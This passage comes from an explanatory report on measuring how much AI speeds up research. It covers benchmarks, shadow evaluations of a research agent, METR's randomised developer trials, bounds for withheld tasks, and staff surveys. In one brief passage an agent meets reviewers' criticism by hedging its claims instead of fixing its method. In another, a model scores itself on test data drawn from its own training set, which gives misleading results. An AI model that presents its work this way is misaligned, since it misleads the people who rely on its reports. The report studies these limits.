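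GPT-5.6 Sol looks far better in TasteVal, where its average final score was 92% of the best expert's. Part of the difference arises because TasteVal measures improvement from a weak solution and InnovationEval from a strong one, so their percentages aren't comparable. Suppose a deliberately weak method scores 40 points, a good existing method 70, an AI system 72 and the best human result 80. The AI system has achieved 80% of the human gain over the weak method (32 ÷ 40), but only 20% of the human gain over the good one (2 ÷ 10).

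InnovationEval's main limit is that it covers only one discovery. Epoch also chose a discovery that had already succeeded, so the comparison leaves out the many ideas that failed in other laboratories. A typical human team with 3,000 hours of chip time might not have matched SDPO either.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, part of a programme called CRUX, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on entire research projects. They gave the agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked researchers who wrote that paper to review the agent's work. They call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

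The usual alternative, submitting AI-written papers to a conference, is a very noisy test. When the conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. A company can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

Kirgis and colleagues ran shadow evaluations on two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about controlling the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data meets unfamiliar data. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for chips. Reviewers gave the agent's papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

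The agent handled the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly all the technical problems by itself, which most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had not expected. Its initial ideas resembled those of the human authors, but it abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. In the study of personalities, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours.

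Automated reviews repeatedly pointed out serious flaws, but the agent responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats rather than changing its approach. It finished both projects with more than half of its model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw much the same failures.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. The human authors worked for months, while the agent worked for six days. A researcher with only six days might also have produced a paper that deserved rejection.

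The study is unusually transparent for its type. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reviewed earlier tests on real, open-ended work and found that almost all lacked basics such as a record of human help or public logs. Kirgis and colleagues recorded every intervention and released the reviews, along with logs for the project whose human paper is now public.

METR added open-ended work to its own tests in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The new tests include tasks that would take people far longer than METR's earlier tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

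In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks come closer to testing the judgement that research requires, but the grades depend on people's opinions, and a test that METR's staff would not use might still be useful to someone else. For the very long tasks, METR estimated how long people would take, which is less reliable than timing them.

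### The selection of tasks that a program can score

Most tests of how well AI does research use tasks that a program can score, because human grading is slow and expensive. AI systems tend to be best at these tasks because of how developers train them. In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts and learns from those that score well, which is much easier when a program can check each attempt. An average over such tasks will therefore overstate how good AI is at research in general.

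Claude Opus 4.8 had a compute multiplier of 0.84x in TasteVal, close to that of the best experts, but both of its papers in the shadow evaluations were clear rejections. Both tests used the same model, so the difference can't come from the model. It could come from the scoring, but also from the length of the projects or the standard of comparison.

To try to isolate the effect of scoring, Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of their tasks so that models had neither the scoring program nor an exact description of what it measured. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14x to 0.057x. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The lower figures also exaggerate how far models would fall behind people who faced the same uncertainty, because the experts had worked on the original versions.

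If hiding the score halves the multiplier for both old and new models, the trend may be the same for less tidy work, though at a lower level. Two models are too few to establish this. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* pointed out that in METR's original time-horizon study, from 2025, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Models have improved greatly since, so that figure is a poor guide to their current abilities.

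Scoring doesn't fully explain the results, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had a clear measure to improve in InnovationEval and still failed to find a good new method. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' solutions by originality, and it found none with a truly new component. Most of the solutions from stronger runs combined known techniques. But the human experts' solutions contained no inventions either, so TasteVal may not require them. Its results don't show whether models would keep up with experts on a problem that known techniques can't solve.

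One reply is that much of the most valuable AI research can also be scored. A company can measure how fast a program runs, how much computing a training method needs or how well a model predicts text. In the NanoGPT speedrun, shallow and moderate ideas produced most of the gain. An AI system good only at improving these scores could save a company a lot of computing power, even if it never wrote a publishable paper.

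People can also turn a vague problem into a scorable one by building a test for it. Models already do some of this. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score, the models made their own test data in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly took this data from its training set, and the resulting scores were often misleading. Opus 5.0 more often looked for public data that resembled its prediction of the hidden test data.

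But a research team also needs tests that measure something worth improving, and METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed tests useful. If people must still design each test and check that a higher score means a better model, AI can take over only as much of the work as their time allows. The reply is strongest for goals such as cheaper training, where a good measure already exists, and weakest for new research directions, where people may not know what to measure.

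How much this matters depends on how much of frontier AI development is open-ended research and how much is improving well-defined measures. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. A company could estimate the split from its own records by listing the changes that most improved its last few models and checking which ones started with a score that a program could compute. It would also have to include failed projects, because open-ended research may have a low success rate and still produce the largest gains.

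## Randomised trials of people working with AI

Most researchers who use AI work alongside it, so testing an AI system on its own is a poor way to judge how much it speeds them up. Measuring the speedup requires an estimate of how long the same work would have taken without AI. Having someone do a task twice doesn't help, because they already know the solution the second time, so trials have to compare different tasks or different people.

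Comparing work done with and without AI is misleading if people choose when to use AI. Suppose a programmer uses it for easy tasks, which take an hour each, and does the hard ones by hand, which take three hours each. The tasks done with AI take a third as long even if AI makes no difference. In a *randomised controlled trial*, researchers decide at random who uses AI, or on which tasks. Task difficulty then tends to balance out between the two groups, as does everything else that affects the time, including things nobody thought to record.

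Some trials randomise which people get AI. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes one in which the institute recruited 500 people online, divided four tasks among them at random, and gave a random group access to a language model. People differ greatly in skill, so these trials need many of them. Randomising which of each person's tasks they can do with AI takes fewer people, because it compares each person with themselves. Pairing training runs by seed similarly reduces the number of runs needed.

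Even with random assignment, one side of a small trial can get harder tasks by luck. Random assignment also balances only the people and tasks that enter the trial, so the result may not apply to those that stay out.

### METR's early-2025 trial

Early trials often found large gains. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, took about 56% less time than those without it, a task speedup of 2.3x. But a basic web server is a standard exercise that probably appears many times in AI models' training data, and few professional programmers spend much of their time writing one.

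*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran on real work between February and June 2025. The 16 participants were experienced open-source developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

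Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The 246 completed tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, took two hours on average.

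The tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is a task speedup of 0.84x.

By chance, the coin flips had allowed AI on slightly harder tasks, and a simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' predictions of how long each task would take without AI. The developers made these predictions before the coin flip, so its result could not have influenced them.

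The 19% slowdown is the effect of being allowed to use AI, which isn't quite the same as the effect of using it. Screen recordings showed that developers used no AI in about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed. If those tasks took the normal time, the others took about 23% longer than normal.

The developers had defined the tasks in advance, so producing more code with AI could not by itself make them look more productive. With AI allowed, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had predicted a task would take. They also took 19% longer, so they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked. Counting lines of code would therefore have made them look more productive with AI.

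Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the projects were large and complex. AI also lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down, and its output was unreliable. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

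Several of these reasons don't apply to a small new project or to code the programmer has never seen, so the result is compatible with large speedups elsewhere. The result is also out of date, because the developers used models far behind current ones.

### What the developers believed

The trial's most lasting finding is about how well the developers judged AI's effect on their work. Before each task they predicted how much AI would help, and after the trial they estimated how much it had helped. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result.

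| | Change in time with AI | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% | 1.64x |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | −38% | 1.61x |
| Developers' prediction | −24% | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84x |

For a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. Afterwards, they still believed they had needed only 80, but they had actually needed 119.

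The gap between the developers' estimate and the measured result is better established than the slowdown itself. The low end of the confidence interval is a slowdown of only 2%, so the true effect could have been close to zero. But the developers' estimate that AI cut their time by 20% is about five standard errors from the measured result, so a larger trial would be very unlikely to confirm it.

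The developers' predictions for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI allowed and 0.59 without, where 1 is a perfect correlation). They could tell a long task from a short one, but not how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. They did each task only once, so they never found out.

Using AI may also feel faster than it is. In the recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting, reading AI output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which they could easily have mistaken for taking less time, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explains the slowdown.

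The measured times were also self-reported, because the developers logged how long they spent on each task. But remembering how long a task took is much easier than imagining how long it would have taken under other conditions. The recordings were a check on the logs, and other ways of measuring the time gave a similar slowdown. Surveys, including a later one by METR with a median reported speedup of 3x, are hard to trust because they rely on the imagined comparison.

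### The second trial

METR started a new trial in August 2025 to find out whether better tools had changed the result. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the data in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and warned that the data were unreliable.

The trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. The design was largely the same, but more of the new developers worked on small or recent projects.

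| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| 10 who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| 47 new ones | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither result shows by itself that AI saved time. Averaging the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about 6% less time, with an interval from roughly 17% less to 5% more.

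There is better evidence that something changed between the trials. If the first result and the returning developers' result are independent, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Better AI is the obvious explanation, but six of the original developers did not take part again, and those who did were paid less.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than these figures, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. By late 2025, many developers were using AI agents, and a growing number refused to do half their work without AI. One developer from the first trial wanted to help with the second but hesitated, saying, "I really like using AI!" People who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse, and they may also be the people it helps most.

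Developers who did join could keep tasks out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had withheld some because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, though the share of tasks withheld is unknown. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours by hand, so the trial could not record those tenfold speedups.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. People therefore gave up less money by turning the trial down, which probably increased both kinds of selection. The pay cut also makes the two trials harder to compare, because any difference in their results could be partly due to the kind of person who accepts the lower rate.

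Even for the tasks in the trial, the times became harder to interpret because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. If someone runs two agents for an hour and logs an hour for each task, the records show two hours of work instead of one, and the work appears to take twice as long as it did. If people instead log only the minutes they spent writing instructions and forget the interruptions to their other work, AI can look faster than it was.

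Some developers also did not finish some tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none. Suppose three tasks would take 1, 2 and 9 hours by hand, and the developer gives up on the longest. The average time without AI then appears to be 1.5 hours instead of 4, which hides most of the time AI could have saved. Other developers said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote, so tasks that took the same time did not always produce comparable work.

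METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this kind of trial "now unreliable" because the more useful people find AI, the fewer will agree to work without it. The same trial will therefore tend to understate the speedup by more each year, which is a problem for anyone tracking AI's effect over time.

### How much the missing work could matter

Suppose a developer has work that would take 30 hours without AI, and they submit 20 hours of it to a trial and withhold the other 10. In the trial, AI cuts the time by 4%, so the 20 hours become 19.2. The withheld work would go three times as fast with AI, so it would take 3.3 hours. All the work together would then take 22.5 hours with AI, so the true speedup is 30 ÷ 22.5, or about 1.33x, while the trial would measure only 1.04x.

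In general,

time with AI ÷ time without AI = (1 − w) × t + w ÷ s

where w is the share of the work that people withheld, t is the time ratio in the trial (0.96 here) and s is the speedup on the withheld work. The overall speedup is 1 divided by the result.

Nobody knows s, because the trial has no data on withheld work. But a researcher can still calculate the highest and lowest speedups compatible with the data, an approach economists call *partial identification*. The upper bound needs no assumption about s. Even if AI did the withheld work instantly, the submitted work would still take 19.2 hours, so the overall speedup can't be more than 30 ÷ 19.2, or 1.56x.

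The lower bound does need an assumption, and a natural one is that AI wouldn't slow down the withheld work, since people withheld it because they wanted to use AI. The total is then at most 29.2 hours, so the speedup is at least 1.03x. But the developers in the first trial also expected AI to help, and it slowed their tasks by 19%. If it slowed the withheld work by the same amount, the overall speedup would be 0.96x.

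The bounds get wider as the withheld share grows. In this table, the submitted work always takes 4% less time with AI.

| Share of work withheld | Withheld work gains nothing | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.04x | 1.11x | 1.14x | 1.16x |
| One third | 1.03x | 1.33x | 1.49x | 1.56x |
| Half | 1.02x | 1.55x | 1.89x | 2.08x |

The trial's result is still useful when a tenth of the work is missing, because even extreme assumptions move it only to 1.16x. But if half is missing, the data are consistent both with AI having almost no effect and with AI doubling the speed of work.

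These bounds leave out sampling error, which also matters. The interval for METR's new developers runs from 15% less time to 9% more. If a third of the work was withheld, combining the bad end of that interval with no gain on the withheld work gives a speedup of 0.94x, and combining the good end with instant completion of the withheld work gives 1.76x. This range is a much fairer account of what such a trial can establish than a single number. It still covers only developers who took part, so including those who refused would require a separate assumption.

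It's important to measure the withheld share by how long the work would take by hand. If a third of the hours people work now, with AI, go to tasks that AI makes three times faster, those tasks would fill far more than a third of the time without AI. Thirty hours of today's work would then take about 51 hours by hand, and the speedup would be 1.69x instead of 1.33x. The higher figure includes the full time saved on low-value tasks that people do only because AI makes them quick.

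### Does AI help more where people expect it to?

METR calls its estimates a likely lower bound because people withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. This assumes that their expectations were at least roughly right. In the first trial, developers were wrong about AI's average effect, but they could still have been right about which tasks it would help with most.

The data from the second trial allow a partial test, because developers again made predictions before each coin flip. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) split the tasks by whether developers expected AI to save at least an hour. AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where they did, by 5% on the rest, and by 6% across the whole sample.

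METR's argument depends on this pattern, but the evidence for the pattern is weak. TFD, a pseudonymous blogger, tried several cutoffs and chose one hour partly because it made the difference large, a small case of the winner's curse. TFD gave no confidence intervals, and it is hard to show from this sample that AI had any effect at all.

TFD also estimated the effect for each developer, and the largest was a 25% reduction in time, a speedup of 1.33x. The statistical model shrinks each person's estimate towards the group average. This limits the role of luck in the highest figure, though it can hide real differences between people who completed only a few tasks.

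Finally, TFD makes a rough guess at the effect of the missing work. It assumes that half of the tasks and developers are missing, and that they resemble the most favourable ones in the data. This gives 20% less time, or a 1.25x speedup. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour large speedups, but the result isn't an upper bound. If developers withheld every task that AI makes ten times faster, no task in the data would resemble the missing ones. With half the work missing, the table above allows a speedup of up to 2.08x.

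Speedups can also be estimated from work people do outside trials. METR had an AI model read 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026, and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. METR meant this method to give an upper bound on the productivity gain, since it covers only tasks for which people chose to use AI. The method includes the kind of work that was missing from the trial, but it relies on the model's guesses about how long tasks would take without AI instead of a randomised comparison.

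A better trial would reduce the share of work that is missing. Developers could list all their upcoming tasks, including those they refuse to submit, and estimate how long each would take without AI. This would give a figure for w. The researchers could then pick a few of the withheld tasks at random and offer developers enough money to include them. Even a handful would help to estimate s, which otherwise has to be assumed.

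For a similar reason, METR has considered shorter, more intensive trials with better pay. It has also considered assigning each developer to use AI on all of their tasks or on none. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them would refuse to join, and differences in skill between them would make the results noisier.

### Two models on one task

In November 2026 METR tried a design that doesn't ask anyone to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot study, which randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time for the same task, which was to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster.

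People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8x.

This design addresses most of the problems in the second trial. Participants had little reason to refuse, since everyone got a capable model. They could not withhold tasks, because METR chose the task. Because only active human time counted, it also mattered less if participants did other things while an agent ran. Someone used to the newest model might still drop out or make less effort after being assigned an older one, but using an older model is a much smaller sacrifice than working by hand.

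The drawback is that the 1.8x compares two AI models, so it isn't a speedup over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast on this task as they would be by hand, Fable 5 would make them 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, Fable 5's speedup over working by hand would be 1.8x. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down as much as the early-2025 tools did, that speedup would be about 1.5x. The pilot can't distinguish between these cases because nobody worked without AI.

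Repeating the comparison for each new model would show how quickly the tools are improving, which may matter more to a forecaster than the total speedup. But multiplying the results to estimate the total speedup also compounds their errors. If each of four comparisons has a standard error of 15%, their product has a standard error of about 30%.

The speedup also depends on the result both groups have to reach. Suppose the script takes an hour to run at first. People with the older model get it down to 30 minutes after 3 hours of work and to 20 minutes after 8 hours, while people with the newer model reach the same points after 2.5 and 4.4 hours. The speedup is 1.2x at the first point and 1.8x at the second. TasteVal's compute multiplier varies in the same way, because late improvements come slowly.

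When each person does a single task, they provide only one measurement, and differences between people create a lot of noise. In a trial with ten people per group, where about two-thirds of people finish within a factor of 1.65 of the typical time, a measured speedup of 1.8x would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1x to 2.9x. With forty people per group, the interval would be about 1.4x to 2.2x.

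More participants would not make the task more representative. A program can score it, and such tasks suit AI unusually well. The participants were also working on a script that METR had given them, whereas the developers in the first trial knew their own code so well that AI had little to offer. For both reasons, the gain from a better model could be smaller in everyday research. The pilot also covers one task instead of a researcher's whole job, so 1.8x doesn't measure researcher uplift.

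Using several tasks would help, particularly if some had no automatic score. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of such trials. One solution the paper describes is a shared library of standard tasks, so that different teams could test different models on the same work. The tasks would need replacing from time to time, since a published task can end up in a new model's training data.

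A fixed task also makes it easier to bring back a group without AI. METR's second trial asked developers to do half of their own work without AI for $50 an hour, and many refused. Eight hours on somebody else's script is a much smaller request, and people might agree to it for a good fee. Even a small group without AI would provide a starting point for the chain of comparisons between models, as long as people could still make progress on the task without AI.

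## Surveys of how much faster people think they work

People can answer a survey without giving up AI. A company can ask about an unreleased model, and about a researcher's whole job instead of one fixed task. But every answer is a *self-report*, meaning that the person or AI system whose work is in question estimates the speedup.

Respondents have to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI, and any error in that estimate carries over into the speedup they report. If a job took 10 hours with AI and would have taken 20 without it, someone who estimates 30 hours will report a 3x speedup instead of 2x.

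The longer people use AI, the harder it is for them to estimate how much faster it makes them. Anthropic quotes one employee who had not written any code for about five months and would have to guess how fast they could still work by hand. People may also think first of the tasks that AI has just made quick and overlook the slower ones that now fill most of their week. In METR's early-2025 trial, AI slowed developers down, but they thought it had saved them time.

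AI also changes what people choose to work on, so the question "how much faster are you?" can have several correct answers.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

METR distinguishes three measures. *Uplift on old tasks* is how many times faster AI makes the mix of work that someone would do without it. *Uplift on new tasks* is how many times longer the mix of work they do with AI would take without it. *Uplift in value* is how many times more valuable their output is with AI, given the same working hours. Researcher uplift, which counts only useful output, is an uplift in value.

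Suppose a researcher used to spend four hours a day coding and four on other work. AI makes the coding four times faster, which frees three hours. The researcher spends them building dashboards, which are pages of charts for following experiments. Building the dashboards by hand would have taken 30 hours, and they are as valuable as six hours of the old work.

| | Hours with AI | Hours by hand | Value, in hours of old work |
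|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Other work | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Dashboards | 3 | 30 | 6 |
| Total | 8 | 38 | 14 |

The old tasks now take five hours instead of eight, so uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6x. The new day's work would have taken 38 hours by hand, so uplift on new tasks is 38 ÷ 8 = 4.75x. The day produces 14 hours' worth of value instead of eight, so uplift in value is 14 ÷ 8 = 1.75x.

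A researcher who reports a 4.75x speedup is right about how long the day's work would have taken by hand. But that work included dashboards that would have taken 30 hours by hand and were worth only six hours of work, so nobody would have made them without AI.

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe how one of them began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. Each app would have taken months by hand and now took minutes, but the gain in value was modest. He had built almost no apps before, which suggests the apps were never worth much effort to him.

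### Why value falls between the other two

METR argues that uplift in value is at least as large as uplift on old tasks and at most as large as uplift on new tasks. The result comes from the economics of price indices, where economists use the same reasoning to work out how price changes affect people who can change what they buy.

The proof assumes that people choose the most valuable mix of work they can do in the time they have, both with and without AI, and that doing k times as much of every task produces k times the value.

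Let O be the uplift on old tasks, V the uplift in value, N the uplift on new tasks, and T the number of hours in a working day.

With AI, the old day's work takes T ÷ O hours, so in a full day the person could do O times as much of every old task. That would be worth O times as much as the old day. The person chooses the most valuable mix of tasks available, so the new day must be worth at least that much, which means V ≥ O.

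By hand, the new day's work would take N × T hours. In a single day without AI, the person could have done 1/N of every new task, which would be worth 1/N as much as the new day. They chose the old mix instead, so the old day must be worth at least that much. Therefore V ≤ N, and

O ≤ V ≤ N.

The researcher with the dashboards could have spent the three free hours on the old mix of work instead. At 1.6 times the old speed, that would have produced 4.8 hours' worth of value. The dashboards were worth six hours, so they were the better choice, and V was higher than O.

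If the dashboards had been worth only one hour of the old work, uplift in value would have been 9 ÷ 8, or about 1.13x, which is below the uplift on old tasks. The ordering fails here because the researcher chose badly. METR acknowledges that people may divide their time based on how much they think AI helps, or spend time on a tool now because they expect it to be useful later. Some may also build dashboards because they enjoy it.

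The three measures differ more when AI speeds up some kinds of work more than others. In another of METR's examples, an engineer splits the day between documents and code, and needs both. If AI makes the coding five times faster and leaves the documents unchanged, uplift is 1.67x on old tasks, 2.24x in value and 3x on new tasks.

### METR's survey of 349 workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. The median answer to a question about speed was 3x.

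In three other questions about value, people estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The medians for these questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

The answer for speed was higher, as the ordering predicts if people were thinking of their new tasks. METR had expected an even larger gap, because a few Cadillac tasks can raise the speed figure a lot. If an academic spends 10% of the week on a website that would take 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't help with anything else, uplift on new tasks is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x.

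Respondents also estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and they expected 2.5x by March 2027.

The overlapping questions let METR check people's answers against each other. Someone who would need two months without AI to match last month's work should also say they would have produced half the value in one month without it. Answers to these two questions differed noticeably, so the wording alone affected the result. The question about copies also didn't clearly give the highest figures, though METR expected it to because several people can't divide up work perfectly.

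Individual answers to the value questions were moderately correlated. METR gave each response penalty points for problems such as working hours that added up to more than 150%, or speed and value answers that pointed in opposite directions. It removed the 10 of 359 responses that had too many points. Only about a third of people had none, though most of the main results did not depend on where METR set the limit.

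Consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate. Respondents could all believe AI helped them twice as much as it did and still answer every question consistently. They could also notice that the questions overlapped and make their answers match.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff know about the early-2025 trial and corrected for overconfidence. But they may have corrected too much, or they may do work that AI helps with less. The survey can't separate these explanations because it didn't measure anyone's output.

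METR also looked closely at the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results for two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described AI abilities that METR found hard to believe. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought this increased speed or quantity more than value. The other two had given too little information to judge. The winner's curse should be strongest among people selected for extreme answers, so the review provides little evidence about the typical answer of 2x.

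The sample is a bigger problem. METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. If a tenth of the people emailed were AI enthusiasts, and 6% of them responded compared with 1.5% of everyone else, the overall response rate would be about 2%, but enthusiasts would make up 31% of the respondents. Emailing ten times as many people would not change that share. METR paid about 70% of participants, $200 on average, which may have attracted some people with no strong views about AI. Even so, the medians describe the people who responded, and could differ greatly from the medians for technical workers in general.

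As a check that didn't involve speed or value, METR asked people how much salary they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29%, which suggests that they value the tools highly. But this is weak evidence about output, because employers receive most of the benefit when workers get more done. METR also had to use an AI model to estimate people's salaries, and some people offered more than their estimated pay.

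### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic's surveys have the advantage of covering people who build frontier models. In an early survey, staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive as a result. The figures have risen since.

| Survey | People | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 1.3x to 8x, with a median of 2x and a mean of 2.5x |
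| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | 130 | Median and geometric mean of about 4x |
| METR, all AI tools | 349 | Median of 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value |

Anthropic gave the Opus 4.6 results as percentage gains, ranging from 30% to 700% with a mean of 152%. A gain of 100% means twice the output, so 700% is 8x and 152% is 2.52x. Because only 16 people answered, removing one 700% answer would lower the mean gain from 152% to 115%.

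The same 16 people answered a question about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic used the answers as its main evidence that the model could not automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the survey's design. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which covered every probability below 50%. The heading above the question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which could have encouraged people to rate the model lower.

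Five people initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them, but not the other eleven, and then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question.

Checking only one kind of answer creates a selection effect even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose the question was misread by one of the five people who thought the model might meet the threshold and by two of the other eleven. Correcting only the five would lower the count to four, while correcting everyone would raise it to six. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, and it agreed, based on other evidence, that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. In a similar survey of 18 people about Mythos Preview, one person thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic suspected that the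 figures would fall after follow-up conversations, as they had before, but it did not hold any this time.

The 4x figure for Mythos Preview is the average from a separate Slack poll of 130 research staff in March 2026. The median was also about 4x, so around half of them gave an answer at least that high, and the average was not the result of a few extreme claims.

METR later wrote that it suspected respondents to Anthropic's surveys were overestimating their gains. It guessed that they had compared how long their current tasks take with how long those tasks would take without AI. This comparison measures uplift on new tasks, which is normally higher than uplift in value.

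Anthropic's description of the poll seems to rule this out, because the question was about output on the kinds of projects people would have worked on regardless. If staff had answered accurately about exactly the tasks they would have done without AI, 4x would be their uplift on old tasks, and their uplift in value would be even higher.

But the mix of tasks can change within a project. METR made this point about an estimate that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. The estimate assumes that Claude makes certain categories of work, such as translation, five times faster. That figure came from requests people had made to Claude, and they may have made those requests because Claude was especially good at them. Similarly, a researcher on the same project might now run ten extra analyses that nobody would have done by hand.

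Anthropic itself expected the true uplift in March to be "somewhat lower" than 4x. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed 1.55x, or 1.75x for engineering work alone, with low confidence in both. Greenblatt meant uplift in the strict sense, across all of a person's work, so much of the gap between 1.55x and 4x could come from different definitions. Greenblatt also complained that when Anthropic first published the figure, it did not give the survey question or say how long people had spent answering it.

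### A check against code output

Anthropic's code output provides a partial check on the poll. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from the eightfold rise in code per contributor between 2021–2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The simplest version of Kwa's model is

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If β is one half and other work is no faster, uplift in value is the square root of 8, or 2.83x. The exponent reflects diminishing returns, since extra code is worth less without extra thinking to go with it.

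The model assumes that code and other work can replace each other to a moderate degree. Kwa varied this assumption widely, and the result stayed between 2.75x and 2.91x. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the result falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5x.

Reaching 4x with this formula would also require all the other work to go twice as fast (the square root of 8 × 2 is 4). This is possible, but Anthropic's staff named research taste and managing long, ambiguous tasks among Mythos Preview's weaknesses.

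Kwa's estimate depends on the 8x figure, which would overstate the gain in useful output if AI writes longer code to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task with it (interval 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code is longer by the same factor, useful output rose only 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate falls to about 2x.

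Some of the code may also be for Cadillac tasks. Kwa mentions a colleague's project at METR that redid an entire statistical method for one check. Nate Rush, also of METR, objected that Kwa was relying too much on a single measure. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of it has very little value, the real increase could be closer to 2.5-fold. The simple formula then gives an uplift of 1.6x.

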